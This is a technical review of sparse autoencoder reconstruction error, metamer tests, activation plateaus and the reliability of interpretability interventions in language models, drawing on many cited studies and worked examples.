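Dense content is anything in the activation that no short list of directions can describe, such as random noise spread over every dimension. Introduced error consists of mistakes about features the SAE has learned, such as giving one the wrong strength. The linear part of the reconstruction error may hold mostly missing features and dense content, and the nonlinear part mostly introduced error.

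Checking this requires activations whose contents are known in advance. Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known latent directions, as if they were activations, and passed them through the SAE again with some latents switched off. They added noise before this second pass to simulate dense content, and after it to simulate introduced error. The regression's estimates of dense content and introduced error correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of the corresponding noise, and much more weakly with the other kind.

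The same check failed on vectors built from random directions, even without noise. The interpretation therefore depends on the model's real features being arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents, which is plausible but unproven.

Engels and colleagues also chose an SAE whose error had linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs explained about 46% of the variance in the linear part and about 41% in the nonlinear part. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences fit the idea that the linear part holds more unlearned features, but they are small. Since an SAE could explain about 41% of the nonlinear part's variance, that part also has plenty of regular structure and is not just noise.

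The regression predicts the error from the full activation, whereas a metamer test depends on what the code determines. High linear predictability therefore does not suggest that the code already contains the missing information. In the example with two numbers, the activation completely determines the ignored number, but the code gives no information about it.

### What larger dictionaries add

Researchers can also look for missing features by training a larger SAE and checking what its latents add to a smaller one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call this SAE stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They add the contribution of one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction and measure whether the squared error falls or rises.

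Suppose the activation is (3, 2) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), for a squared error of 4. Adding a latent from the larger SAE that contributes (0, 2) reduces the error to 0. Leask and colleagues call such latents novel. Adding a latent that contributes (3, 0), which the small SAE already has, gives (6, 0) and raises the squared error to 13. Leask and colleagues call these reconstruction latents, and use them to replace their counterparts in the small SAE instead of adding them.

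Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by direction. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Most novel latents reduced the error when added. The researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of similar ones. On average, both kinds of step improved the reconstruction.

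Some of the small SAE's error therefore came from features it lacked altogether. This agrees with the regression results, in which widening a dictionary mainly reduced the linear error.

Some unfamiliar latents in a large SAE only combine features that the small one already represents. Suppose a small SAE has latents for three colours and three shapes, and a larger one has a latent for each of the nine combinations. The larger SAE can describe a blue square with one active latent instead of two, which lowers its sparsity penalty, but the description contains no new information. Leask and colleagues found real examples by training an SAE on another SAE's latent directions. A latent for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

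Stitching measures novelty by reconstruction error, so it doesn't establish that the language model uses what a novel latent adds. One could test whether it does by running the model from two activations that match in the small SAE but differ in the novel latent, though other parts of the reconstruction error might differ too.

### Training on a narrower subject

Even a very large dictionary has to leave things out. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but its SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them (cited in O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon*). The model might represent the other boroughs through combinations of latents, or the information might be in the reconstruction error.

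O'Neill and colleagues reasoned that an SAE trained on general text uses most of its latents for common patterns. They trained SAEs for a layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance and degraded the model's predictions less. One medical SAE had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear. The general SAE's latents that responded to the medical text included ones for the words "often" and "get".

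The medical SAEs left a smaller error than the general ones, and a linear rule predicted less of it. This would be expected if the medical SAEs had learned features that the general ones left in their linear error. But some of the improvement may simply be because most of the examples were exam questions in a uniform format, which gave the SAEs less variety to represent. A medical SAE would presumably leave a larger error on other subjects.

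The text an SAE is trained on can matter for safety. O'Neill and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text lacked latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data had them. Metamers for the SAEs trained on pretraining text could therefore differ in whether the model refuses.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes *SAE Boost*, which trains a second SAE on a general SAE's errors in a particular subject without changing the original latents. If the second SAE's reconstruction of the error is ê, the combined reconstruction is x̂ + ê. A metamer of the combined description must match both codes, so any remaining mismatch must come from something both SAEs missed.

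### How one direction can hide the rest

The percentages in these studies depend on how variance is spread across the activation. Delisle and Tan derived how much error a single dominant direction can hide. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share outside it / total unexplained share ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

as long as the SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly. For the 97% share in GPT-2, the ratio is about 33.

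This correction hardly affects the SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied, for which Delisle and Tan measured median ratios of only 1.02 to 1.05. The ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for a collection of Qwen SAEs. In the layers they tested, excluding the roughly 0.8% of Qwen activations with extreme lengths lowered the ratio to about 1.03. Two SAEs that each leave 5% unexplained may therefore miss very different amounts of the remaining content.

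Dominant directions can also make ablations misleading. An SAE may produce one large value from several latents whose other contributions cancel. For example, latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 50, add up to (80, 0). Removing the second latent leaves (40, 30), which halves the first coordinate but also changes the second from 0 to 30.

To find out which change raised the loss, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal raised it most and removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100% of the average loss increase from removing the whole latent. Much of these latents' apparent importance therefore seems to come from errors that the ablation creates.

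On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the dominant direction. Most of the rest of the activation at those tokens therefore went into the error. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the error outside that direction by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model.

### Latents just below the cutoff

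The error can also contain things that the SAE has a latent for. Consider a TopK SAE with k = 1 and one latent for each of two numbers. For the activation (3.0, 2.9), it keeps only the first latent:

| | Before | After a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3.0, 2.9) | (2.9, 3.0) |
| Reconstruction | (3.0, 0) | (0, 3.0) |
| Error | (0, 2.9) | (2.9, 0) |

The activation has moved by only about 0.14, but the reconstruction has moved by about 4.2 and the error by about 4.1 in the opposite direction. If a later layer uses both numbers, it uses the second equally whether it is in the error or the reconstruction.

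Such switches are common. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied five pairs of public TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small language models. In 74 to 89% of cases, setting one latent to zero at the earlier layer changed which latents the later SAE selected. In those cases, latents that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the later SAE's code.

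Standard methods for predicting the effect of such an intervention assume that the same latents stay active. Li's method predicts how every latent's pre-selection value changes, then reapplies the TopK rule. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median relative error in the predicted code change from 0.739 to 0.121.

However, when Li decoded the predicted codes and put them back into the model, the more accurate codes gave worse predictions of how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs would change. Decoding the latents that switched on or off gave a larger change than the actual change in the model's activation. Since x = x̂ + e, the error must have changed in a way that cancelled the excess. Someone who follows only the latents misses this cancellation and can overestimate the effect of an intervention, even if they predict the new code perfectly.

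### Error nodes in circuit graphs

Marks and colleagues added error nodes to circuit-tracing graphs in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues later used them in attribution graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers replace a model's components with transcoders and add each transcoder's error back as a constant. This keeps the model's outputs the same, as holding an SAE's error fixed does, but only on the prompt that supplied the constants. If a component outputs 10 and its transcoder outputs 8, the constant is 2. On another prompt, the component might output 5 and the transcoder 4. Keeping the constant at 2 would give 6 instead of 5, so the constants have to be recomputed for each prompt.

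In the graph, these constants are source nodes, like the input tokens. A researcher can see how an error affects later latents and the output, but cannot trace what produced it. If a model works out the subject of a sentence in a way the transcoder misses, the answer may appear at an error node with no record of how the model computed it. Freezing the error also removes the kind of compensation that Li's results imply occurs when a researcher intervenes on a latent.

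Researchers can still measure how much of a graph they have explained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines two scores for the latents that a researcher has selected and grouped. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through those latents. The completeness score is the share of the connections into every node in the selected graph that comes from grouped latents, with more weight given to nodes that influence the output more.

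Suppose three paths to an output have influences of 5, 3 and 2, and only the last passes through an error node. If the researcher has grouped all the latents on the other two paths, the replacement score is 0.8. In other cases with a score of 0.8, some of the remaining 20% may pass through latents the researcher left out rather than through errors.

Influence through error nodes also differs from unexplained variance, because a small error can carry a large share of the influence if later layers are sensitive to its direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers have called both quantities "dark matter".

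The influence of error nodes depends on the prompt, the model and the transcoders, so no single percentage describes it. Engels and colleagues describe the noise terms in circuit analysis as large, which fits the finding about important errors from the work on end-to-end SAE training.

### Putting parts of the error back

Engels and colleagues tested whether Gemma 2 9B uses the linear and nonlinear parts of the error by adding each to the reconstruction separately. Each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than expected. The nonlinear part therefore affects predictions too, even if the SAE itself introduces much of it.

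*ScopeSAE* appears to be a counterexample, because its reconstructions improved prediction. For each token, it reconstructs the activation at the layer that a gradient calculation identifies as most important for predicting the next token. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this reduced the next-token loss by 0.20, supposedly because the omitted part of the activation was irrelevant to prediction.

The paper's evidence starts with the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the correct token's log-probability fastest. The error was almost perpendicular to this direction. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.010, compared with 0.018 for random directions. The researchers then split the error into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back:

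| Activation given to the later layers | Next-token loss |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction + parallel part | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction + perpendicular part | 4.108 |

Adding the perpendicular part back raised the loss by 0.33, so that part affects the model's predictions. A change perpendicular to the gradient is guaranteed to have no effect on the loss only when the change is very small. Suppose the loss is x₁ + x₂² and the activation is (1, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), so changing x₂ is perpendicular to it. Raising x₂ by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, but raising it by 3 adds 9.

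The reconstruction reduced the loss by 0.44 where the model's most likely token was already correct, but raised it by 0.14 where that token was wrong. This would happen if the part the reconstruction leaves out normally kept the model from being too confident in its top choice. Comparing the reconstruction with simply scaling up the model's output scores, which also makes predictions more confident, would help test this explanation.

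Training the decoder further to match the original model's predictions reduced the KL divergence from 495 to 98 but replaced the 0.20 improvement in loss with a 0.07 increase. The improvement therefore seems to depend on departing from the original model's predictions.

These experiments establish that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affect predictions, as does the part perpendicular to the gradient in *ScopeSAE*. They don't show how much of that effect comes from information missing from the code. For one SAE, Engels and colleagues found that a linear rule could predict 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error from the reconstruction alone. They caution that this is partly because the nonlinear error is calculated by subtracting the reconstruction. Whatever the reason, metamers share a reconstruction, so the predictable part of the error is the same for both and cannot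 cause a mismatch.

A more direct experiment would first train a flexible network to predict the error from the code. Adding the predicted error to the reconstruction would restore what the code already determines. Adding the rest of the actual error would then show how much the model's predictions depend on what the code doesn't determine. Restoring one missing feature at a time would also help. The experiments so far measure the effect of large parts of the error, and none of them connects a particular missing feature, such as one for a London borough, to a particular answer.

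## Whether artificial activations are a fair test

Adding part of an SAE's error back to a reconstruction gives the later layers an activation that probably no text would produce. Most metamers built from the encoder's weights do the same. In the earlier example with two latents, (2, −50) has the same code as (2, 0.5), even if the second number never falls below −1 on real text. If the network behaves strangely at −50, that behaviour may play no part in how it processes text.

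### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit is disconnected, meaning nothing downstream uses it. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it were changed. Only the third carries the input to the output.

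An input of 1 gives the hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying the sum h₁ + h₂ instead, by raising both units equally until their sum is 5, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. This second intervention works by activating the dormant unit h₂, but someone who looked only at outputs might conclude that the network stores its input in h₁ + h₂.

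A metamer test can go wrong in the same way. A description that records only h₃ determines the output for every input. Yet the activation vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1) have the same h₃ and give outputs of 1 and 5. The mismatch shows that the description is not sufficient for all vectors, but no inputs could produce it.

Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that records the order of the two names. DAS optimises a direction so that copying activations along it changes the answer. In the hidden units of one feedforward component, copying along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. Copying the component's whole activation increased the preference by 8%. When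 they removed the part of the direction that the component's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

A direction in the residual stream did much better. Copying along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% in a similar check. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because every update at a token passes through it. This is mildly reassuring for metamers of residual-stream SAEs, though an artificial activation there can still be unnatural.

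Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They ran the same check on h₃ in the copying network. Removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore rejects the one unit that carries the signal. They also note that copying along the feedforward direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

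For Wu and colleagues, only variation within the set of activations that inputs can produce matters. In the copying network, this set is the line (x, 0, x). The misleading activation (3, 2, 1) lies off the line, but so does (1, 0, 5), which came from copying the right unit. The second activation is harmless because the output doesn't depend on h₁. So an activation that no input can produce may still give the right answer for the right reason.

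### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, move activations away from their natural distribution. They call such a departure harmless if it does not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the claim under test.

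A metamer that combines one natural activation's code with the rest of another can still fall outside the region that natural activations occupy. For example, suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc.

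A departure can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an intervention moves a unit partway towards its threshold. In some contexts the output stays the same, but in others the context moves the unit the rest of the way and the answer changes. A matched pair that produces the same output after one prompt might therefore produce different outputs after another.

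To find out whether researchers can detect such cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt but can influence the answer when an intervention moves the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

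Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect misleading interventions, which succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at detecting them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking intervention change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

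Optimisation made the problem worse. In models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on this task worked mainly through those pathways. A search for the code-preserving change with the largest effect is also an optimisation, so it would be pushed towards dormant pathways in the same way.

It is less clear how often such pathways arise without anyone planting them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task relied on this when DAS had to avoid the most obvious directions. These counts could miss many cases, because in the models with planted pathways the same check detected 80 to 94% of cases in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only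 the combination of neuron values was unusual.

### Activation plateaus

Even without dormant pathways, the size of a change affects what a metamer test can detect. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real GPT-2 activations towards random ones, keeping their length constant. The KL divergence barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but it rose immediately when they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

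Their explanation is error correction. In superposition, every active feature interferes slightly with many inactive ones, so the network needs a way to ignore small disturbances. Suppose there are 100 inactive features in perpendicular directions, and the later layers respond to a feature only if its strength exceeds 0.3. A change of length 1 spread evenly over all of them raises each to 0.1 and has no effect, while a change of the same length along a single feature raises it to 1 and triggers a response. Heimersheim warns that there may be a more mundane explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

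Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one prompt's activation to another's in Qwen2 and OLMo models. As they moved from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed fairly steadily. They interpret this as a sign that both activations lie in the same region. Untrained models showed no jumps, and the jumps became sharper with training and with model size. Gemma was an exception, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B and five other models.

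Plateaus can cause a metamer test to miss a flaw in the SAE or to indicate one that isn't there. Suppose the SAE has missed one of the 100 features. A metamer that raises it to 0.2 will produce the same output, although real text might raise it to 1 and change the prediction. But a large enough change in almost any direction will leave the plateau, whether or not the SAE has missed a feature.

The network also seems to suppress some directions more than others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pushed activations along two directions separately and then along mixtures of them. If the plateau ends at distances a₁ and a₂ along the two directions, they describe its edge for a mixture of u along the first and v along the second as roughly

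(u/a₁)ᵖ + (v/a₂)ᵖ = 1

When p is 2, a change split between both directions has the same effect as an equally long change along just one. When p is larger, the split change has to be longer to have the same effect. The measured p was about 2.3 for directions that separate concepts, such as male and female pronouns, between 2 and 2.3 for SAE latent directions, and about 2 for random directions.

With p = 2.3 and a₁ = a₂, an even mixture of two directions needs to be only about 5% longer. If the same formula held for 100 equally sensitive directions, an even mixture would need to be about 35% longer. A random code-preserving change mixes many directions, so error correction may make a code look more complete than it is.

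### Activations built from latents

If a real activation were just a collection of independent parts, one could make a convincing artificial activation by choosing latents and adding up their directions. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried this at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token prompts. Each of their three recipes copies the strengths of the latents active in a real activation but assigns them to different latents:

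- The simplest recipe picks the new latents at random.
- The frequency-matched recipe replaces each latent with one of the ten whose overall frequency is most similar.
- The structured recipe first replaces the strongest latent with one of similar frequency at a typical angle to it. It then chooses the others so that their angles to the new strongest latent match the original angles.

The researchers moved real activations towards each kind of target in up to 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed most sharply. They repeated the experiment with each step covering 1% of the distance to the target.

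| Target | Sharpest change, fixed steps | Sharpest change, % of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 51.7 |
| Random vector, same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 64.9 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.6 | 57.1 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 55.7 |

The structured recipe comes closest to real activations with fixed steps. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that the angles between latents matter. But the structured targets were also closer to the starting activations than the frequency-matched ones, which makes the sharpest change come earlier. Most of their advantage disappears when the position of that change is measured as a share of the distance. The paper's text ranks both matched recipes above random latents on this measure, but in its figures random latents come slightly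 closer to real activations. The first column therefore makes the evidence about angles look stronger than it is.

The plateau experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers moved each kind of activation towards random vectors and recorded how far it could go before the final layer's activation shifted by a set distance. Real activations could be moved furthest. Structured activations could be moved only about as far as random vectors, and frequency-matched ones less far.

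Reconstruction error does not explain the gap. The SAE's reconstructions of real activations also had plateaus, and moving towards them produced the sharpest change at step 41.5 on average, almost the same as for the real activations. The gap must therefore come from which latents were active together in the artificial activations and how strongly.

A dictionary of latents omits those relations, so combining its latents arbitrarily will produce states that the network does not process normally. But the code of a real activation includes the relations, because it records the combination that occurred. Two metamers share that combination, so these results cannot explain a mismatch between them. The results are a reason to start a metamer test from a real activation's code rather than an invented one, at least in the one layer of GPT-2 that the study covered.

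### Making the comparison more natural

The most natural test would use two real inputs with nearly the same code. Prompts that differ only in their last token are especially convenient because all earlier tokens have identical activations in both runs, so the researcher can compare the outputs without altering anything inside the model. OLMo's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 1.3 billion pairs for every opening text. However, even the closest matches will be approximate, and they will often be between words so similar that little else differs.

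Errors taken from other real activations have a realistic size and direction. But one activation's reconstruction may never occur together with another's error, as in the disc example. Adjusting the error to restore the original code also makes it less realistic.

Distance and density checks can exclude extreme cases such as (2, −50), but passing one is weak evidence that an activation is natural. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) add to Liu and Chen's evidence in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They drew random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, which a simple density check would accept. Real activations usually grew somewhat longer through a block of layers, while the random vectors often shrank. At the best layers, this difference separated the two almost perfectly, with scores of 0.965 to 0.997 on the scale where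 0.5 is guessing. After more layers, the random vectors began to grow like real ones, which Finlayson and colleagues take as a sign that the model moves them back into natural regions. Such a correction could also erase a difference between two metamers before it reached the output.

A better model of natural activations might help. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on activations and uses it to keep edited activations close to natural ones. Making a metamer more natural this way may change its code, which has to stay the same. One could alternate between making the activation more natural and restoring its code, but it may not be possible to satisfy both requirements.

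Liu and Chen also check for downstream effects. They rerun the intervention while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. The check worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but much less reliably when only their combination was unnatural. It also needs a set of natural runs for each possible answer, which is manageable for "he" or "she" but not for open-ended text. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activity during the search cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. A worst-case search for metamers could include a similar penalty.

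With a dose-response curve, the researcher doesn't have to choose a single size of change. The researcher moves gradually from the original activation to its metamer, keeping the code the same throughout, and records the output at each step. A mismatch is stronger evidence if it appears while the change is still within the range of variation among real activations than if it appears only far outside that range. A second curve, along a random direction that also preserves the code, shows how far the activation can move without a particular target before the output changes much.

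The curve's endpoint is also informative. Finlayson and colleagues found separate regions for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and moving one token's activation into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request. If a code-preserving change moved an activation from one region to the other, the code would omit something that matters in practice. Predictions unlike those for any real prompt, by contrast, would more likely be a side effect of the artificial activation.

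Each curve takes dozens of runs, and comparing curves requires a threshold for what counts as a change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim abandoned a single threshold because, when they used KL divergence, sensitivity varied between directions by a factor of up to about 70. KL divergence can also make a plateau appear where there is none. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-like KL curve even when they changed the final layer's activation at a constant rate, with no later layer to correct the change. A researcher who used only KL might therefore mistake an effect of the measure for error correction by the network, so it makes sense to record the distance between final-layer activations as well.

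## What passing the test leaves undecided

If a decomposition passes every metamer test, its description contains everything about the activation that affects the output. But its parts could still be the wrong ones, because the network might not use any of them as a unit.

### Relabelling the activation

Consider an activation with two numbers. A later layer makes the model answer in French if x₁ is above 1, and end with a question mark if x₂ is above 1. A researcher who doesn't know this rotates the axes by 45 degrees and describes the activation by

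u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

Together, u and v determine x₁ and x₂, so any two activations with the same description are identical, and the description passes the test. But the later layer uses neither u nor v on its own. From the activation (3, 0), where u is about 2.1 and v about −2.1, the model answers in French without a question mark. Removing v by setting it to zero gives (1.5, 1.5), and the model still answers in French but now adds a question mark.

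Every invertible relabelling of an activation, however complicated, contains the same information, so a metamer test can't tell these descriptions apart. The test measures whether a description is complete, not whether its parts are the ones the network uses.

Changing one part at a time, as in the example, distinguishes the rotated description from the original, but only if there is some limit on which relabellings count. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interchange interventions in which an invertible function first converts the activation into new variables. They proved that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In language models with random weights, they found functions that gave 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of choosing between two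 names, although those models can't do the task. Allowing only linear functions avoids this result, but rotations are linear, so this restriction doesn't identify the right axes by itself.

Sparsity can help choose between the two descriptions. If French answers and question marks rarely occur together, most activations look like (3, 0) or (0, 2). The original description then needs one nonzero number and the rotated one needs two, so a sparsity penalty favours the original. If they always occur together, as in (2, 2) and (3, 3), the rotated description needs only u. A sparsity penalty then favours the rotated axes, even though the later layer still treats the two numbers separately.

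*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a known theorem to work out when sparsity determines the dictionary of a TopK SAE. Two dictionaries must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly and if, in each, different codes with at most k active latents always produce different vectors. SAEs for language models never reconstruct exactly, and nobody can check whether real activations are varied enough. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make sparse codes unique.

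### Checking against known features

To test directly whether an SAE finds the right features, researchers can build artificial activations from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the advantage of matching these numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

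When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a closely related design that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of activations, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

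These SAEs left 29% or more of the variance unexplained, so they might well have failed a metamer test too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a cleaner case because it uses a test model whose true features are known. Its SAE had a normalised squared error of only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between its latents' directions and the true ones was 0.465. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations very accurately even when its directions are largely wrong. A transcoder, which learns what a component does with its input, reached a similarity of 0.709, so learning this seems to narrow down the possibilities.

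No such answer key exists for a commercial language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the SAEs' weights frozen at random values, and compared them with ordinary SAEs. The table gives results for about 160 active latents, with explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs and an editing score for BatchTopK SAEs. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

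| SAE | Restriction | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each latent's direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions stay random | 0.58 | About 0.6 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder rows stay random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as high as the fully trained SAE on automated interpretability, 0.88 against 0.90. In this test, one language model describes each latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent is active.

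This result is weaker than the claim that random SAEs work as well as trained ones. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point anywhere in the remaining dimensions. That is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions. The two fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs. A metamer study could include the same baselines. If a soft-frozen SAE produced as few mismatches as a trained one, passing the test would be no evidence that training had found the right directions.

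Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents were about as easy to describe as those from the trained model, and the reconstructions were about as accurate. This is plausibly because text is sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network largely preserves that sparsity.

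Heap and colleagues found one measure that separated trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in random models they still responded to only one or a few. An SAE for a random network could also correctly pass a metamer test, because its code could be complete even though the network has learned nothing. So anyone who takes a pass as evidence that the latents are *learned* concepts needs to run the same test on a randomised copy of the model.

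### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE's latents were the network's own parts, training a second SAE from a different random start should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

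In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents were shared between training runs. In a smaller SAE for Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of the unshared latents had good descriptions. Agreement between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and higher with longer training or the older ReLU design.

A latent that doesn't reappear in a second SAE might be an accident of training, or the second SAE might describe the same content along different axes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to find out. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none. In every SAE, the latents that almost never reappeared still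 occupied much the same subspace. As in the rotation example, different random starts led to different axes for a shared region.

The unstable latents also mattered less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. They were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage. A low overlap between two SAEs therefore doesn't mean that most of what they capture of the model's behaviour is arbitrary.

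Some of the disagreement may also come from too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents strictly matched those from the large run after 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions worked nearly as well at 5 million as at 500 million. Scores on a test based on the model's output could therefore stop improving long before the latents stabilize.

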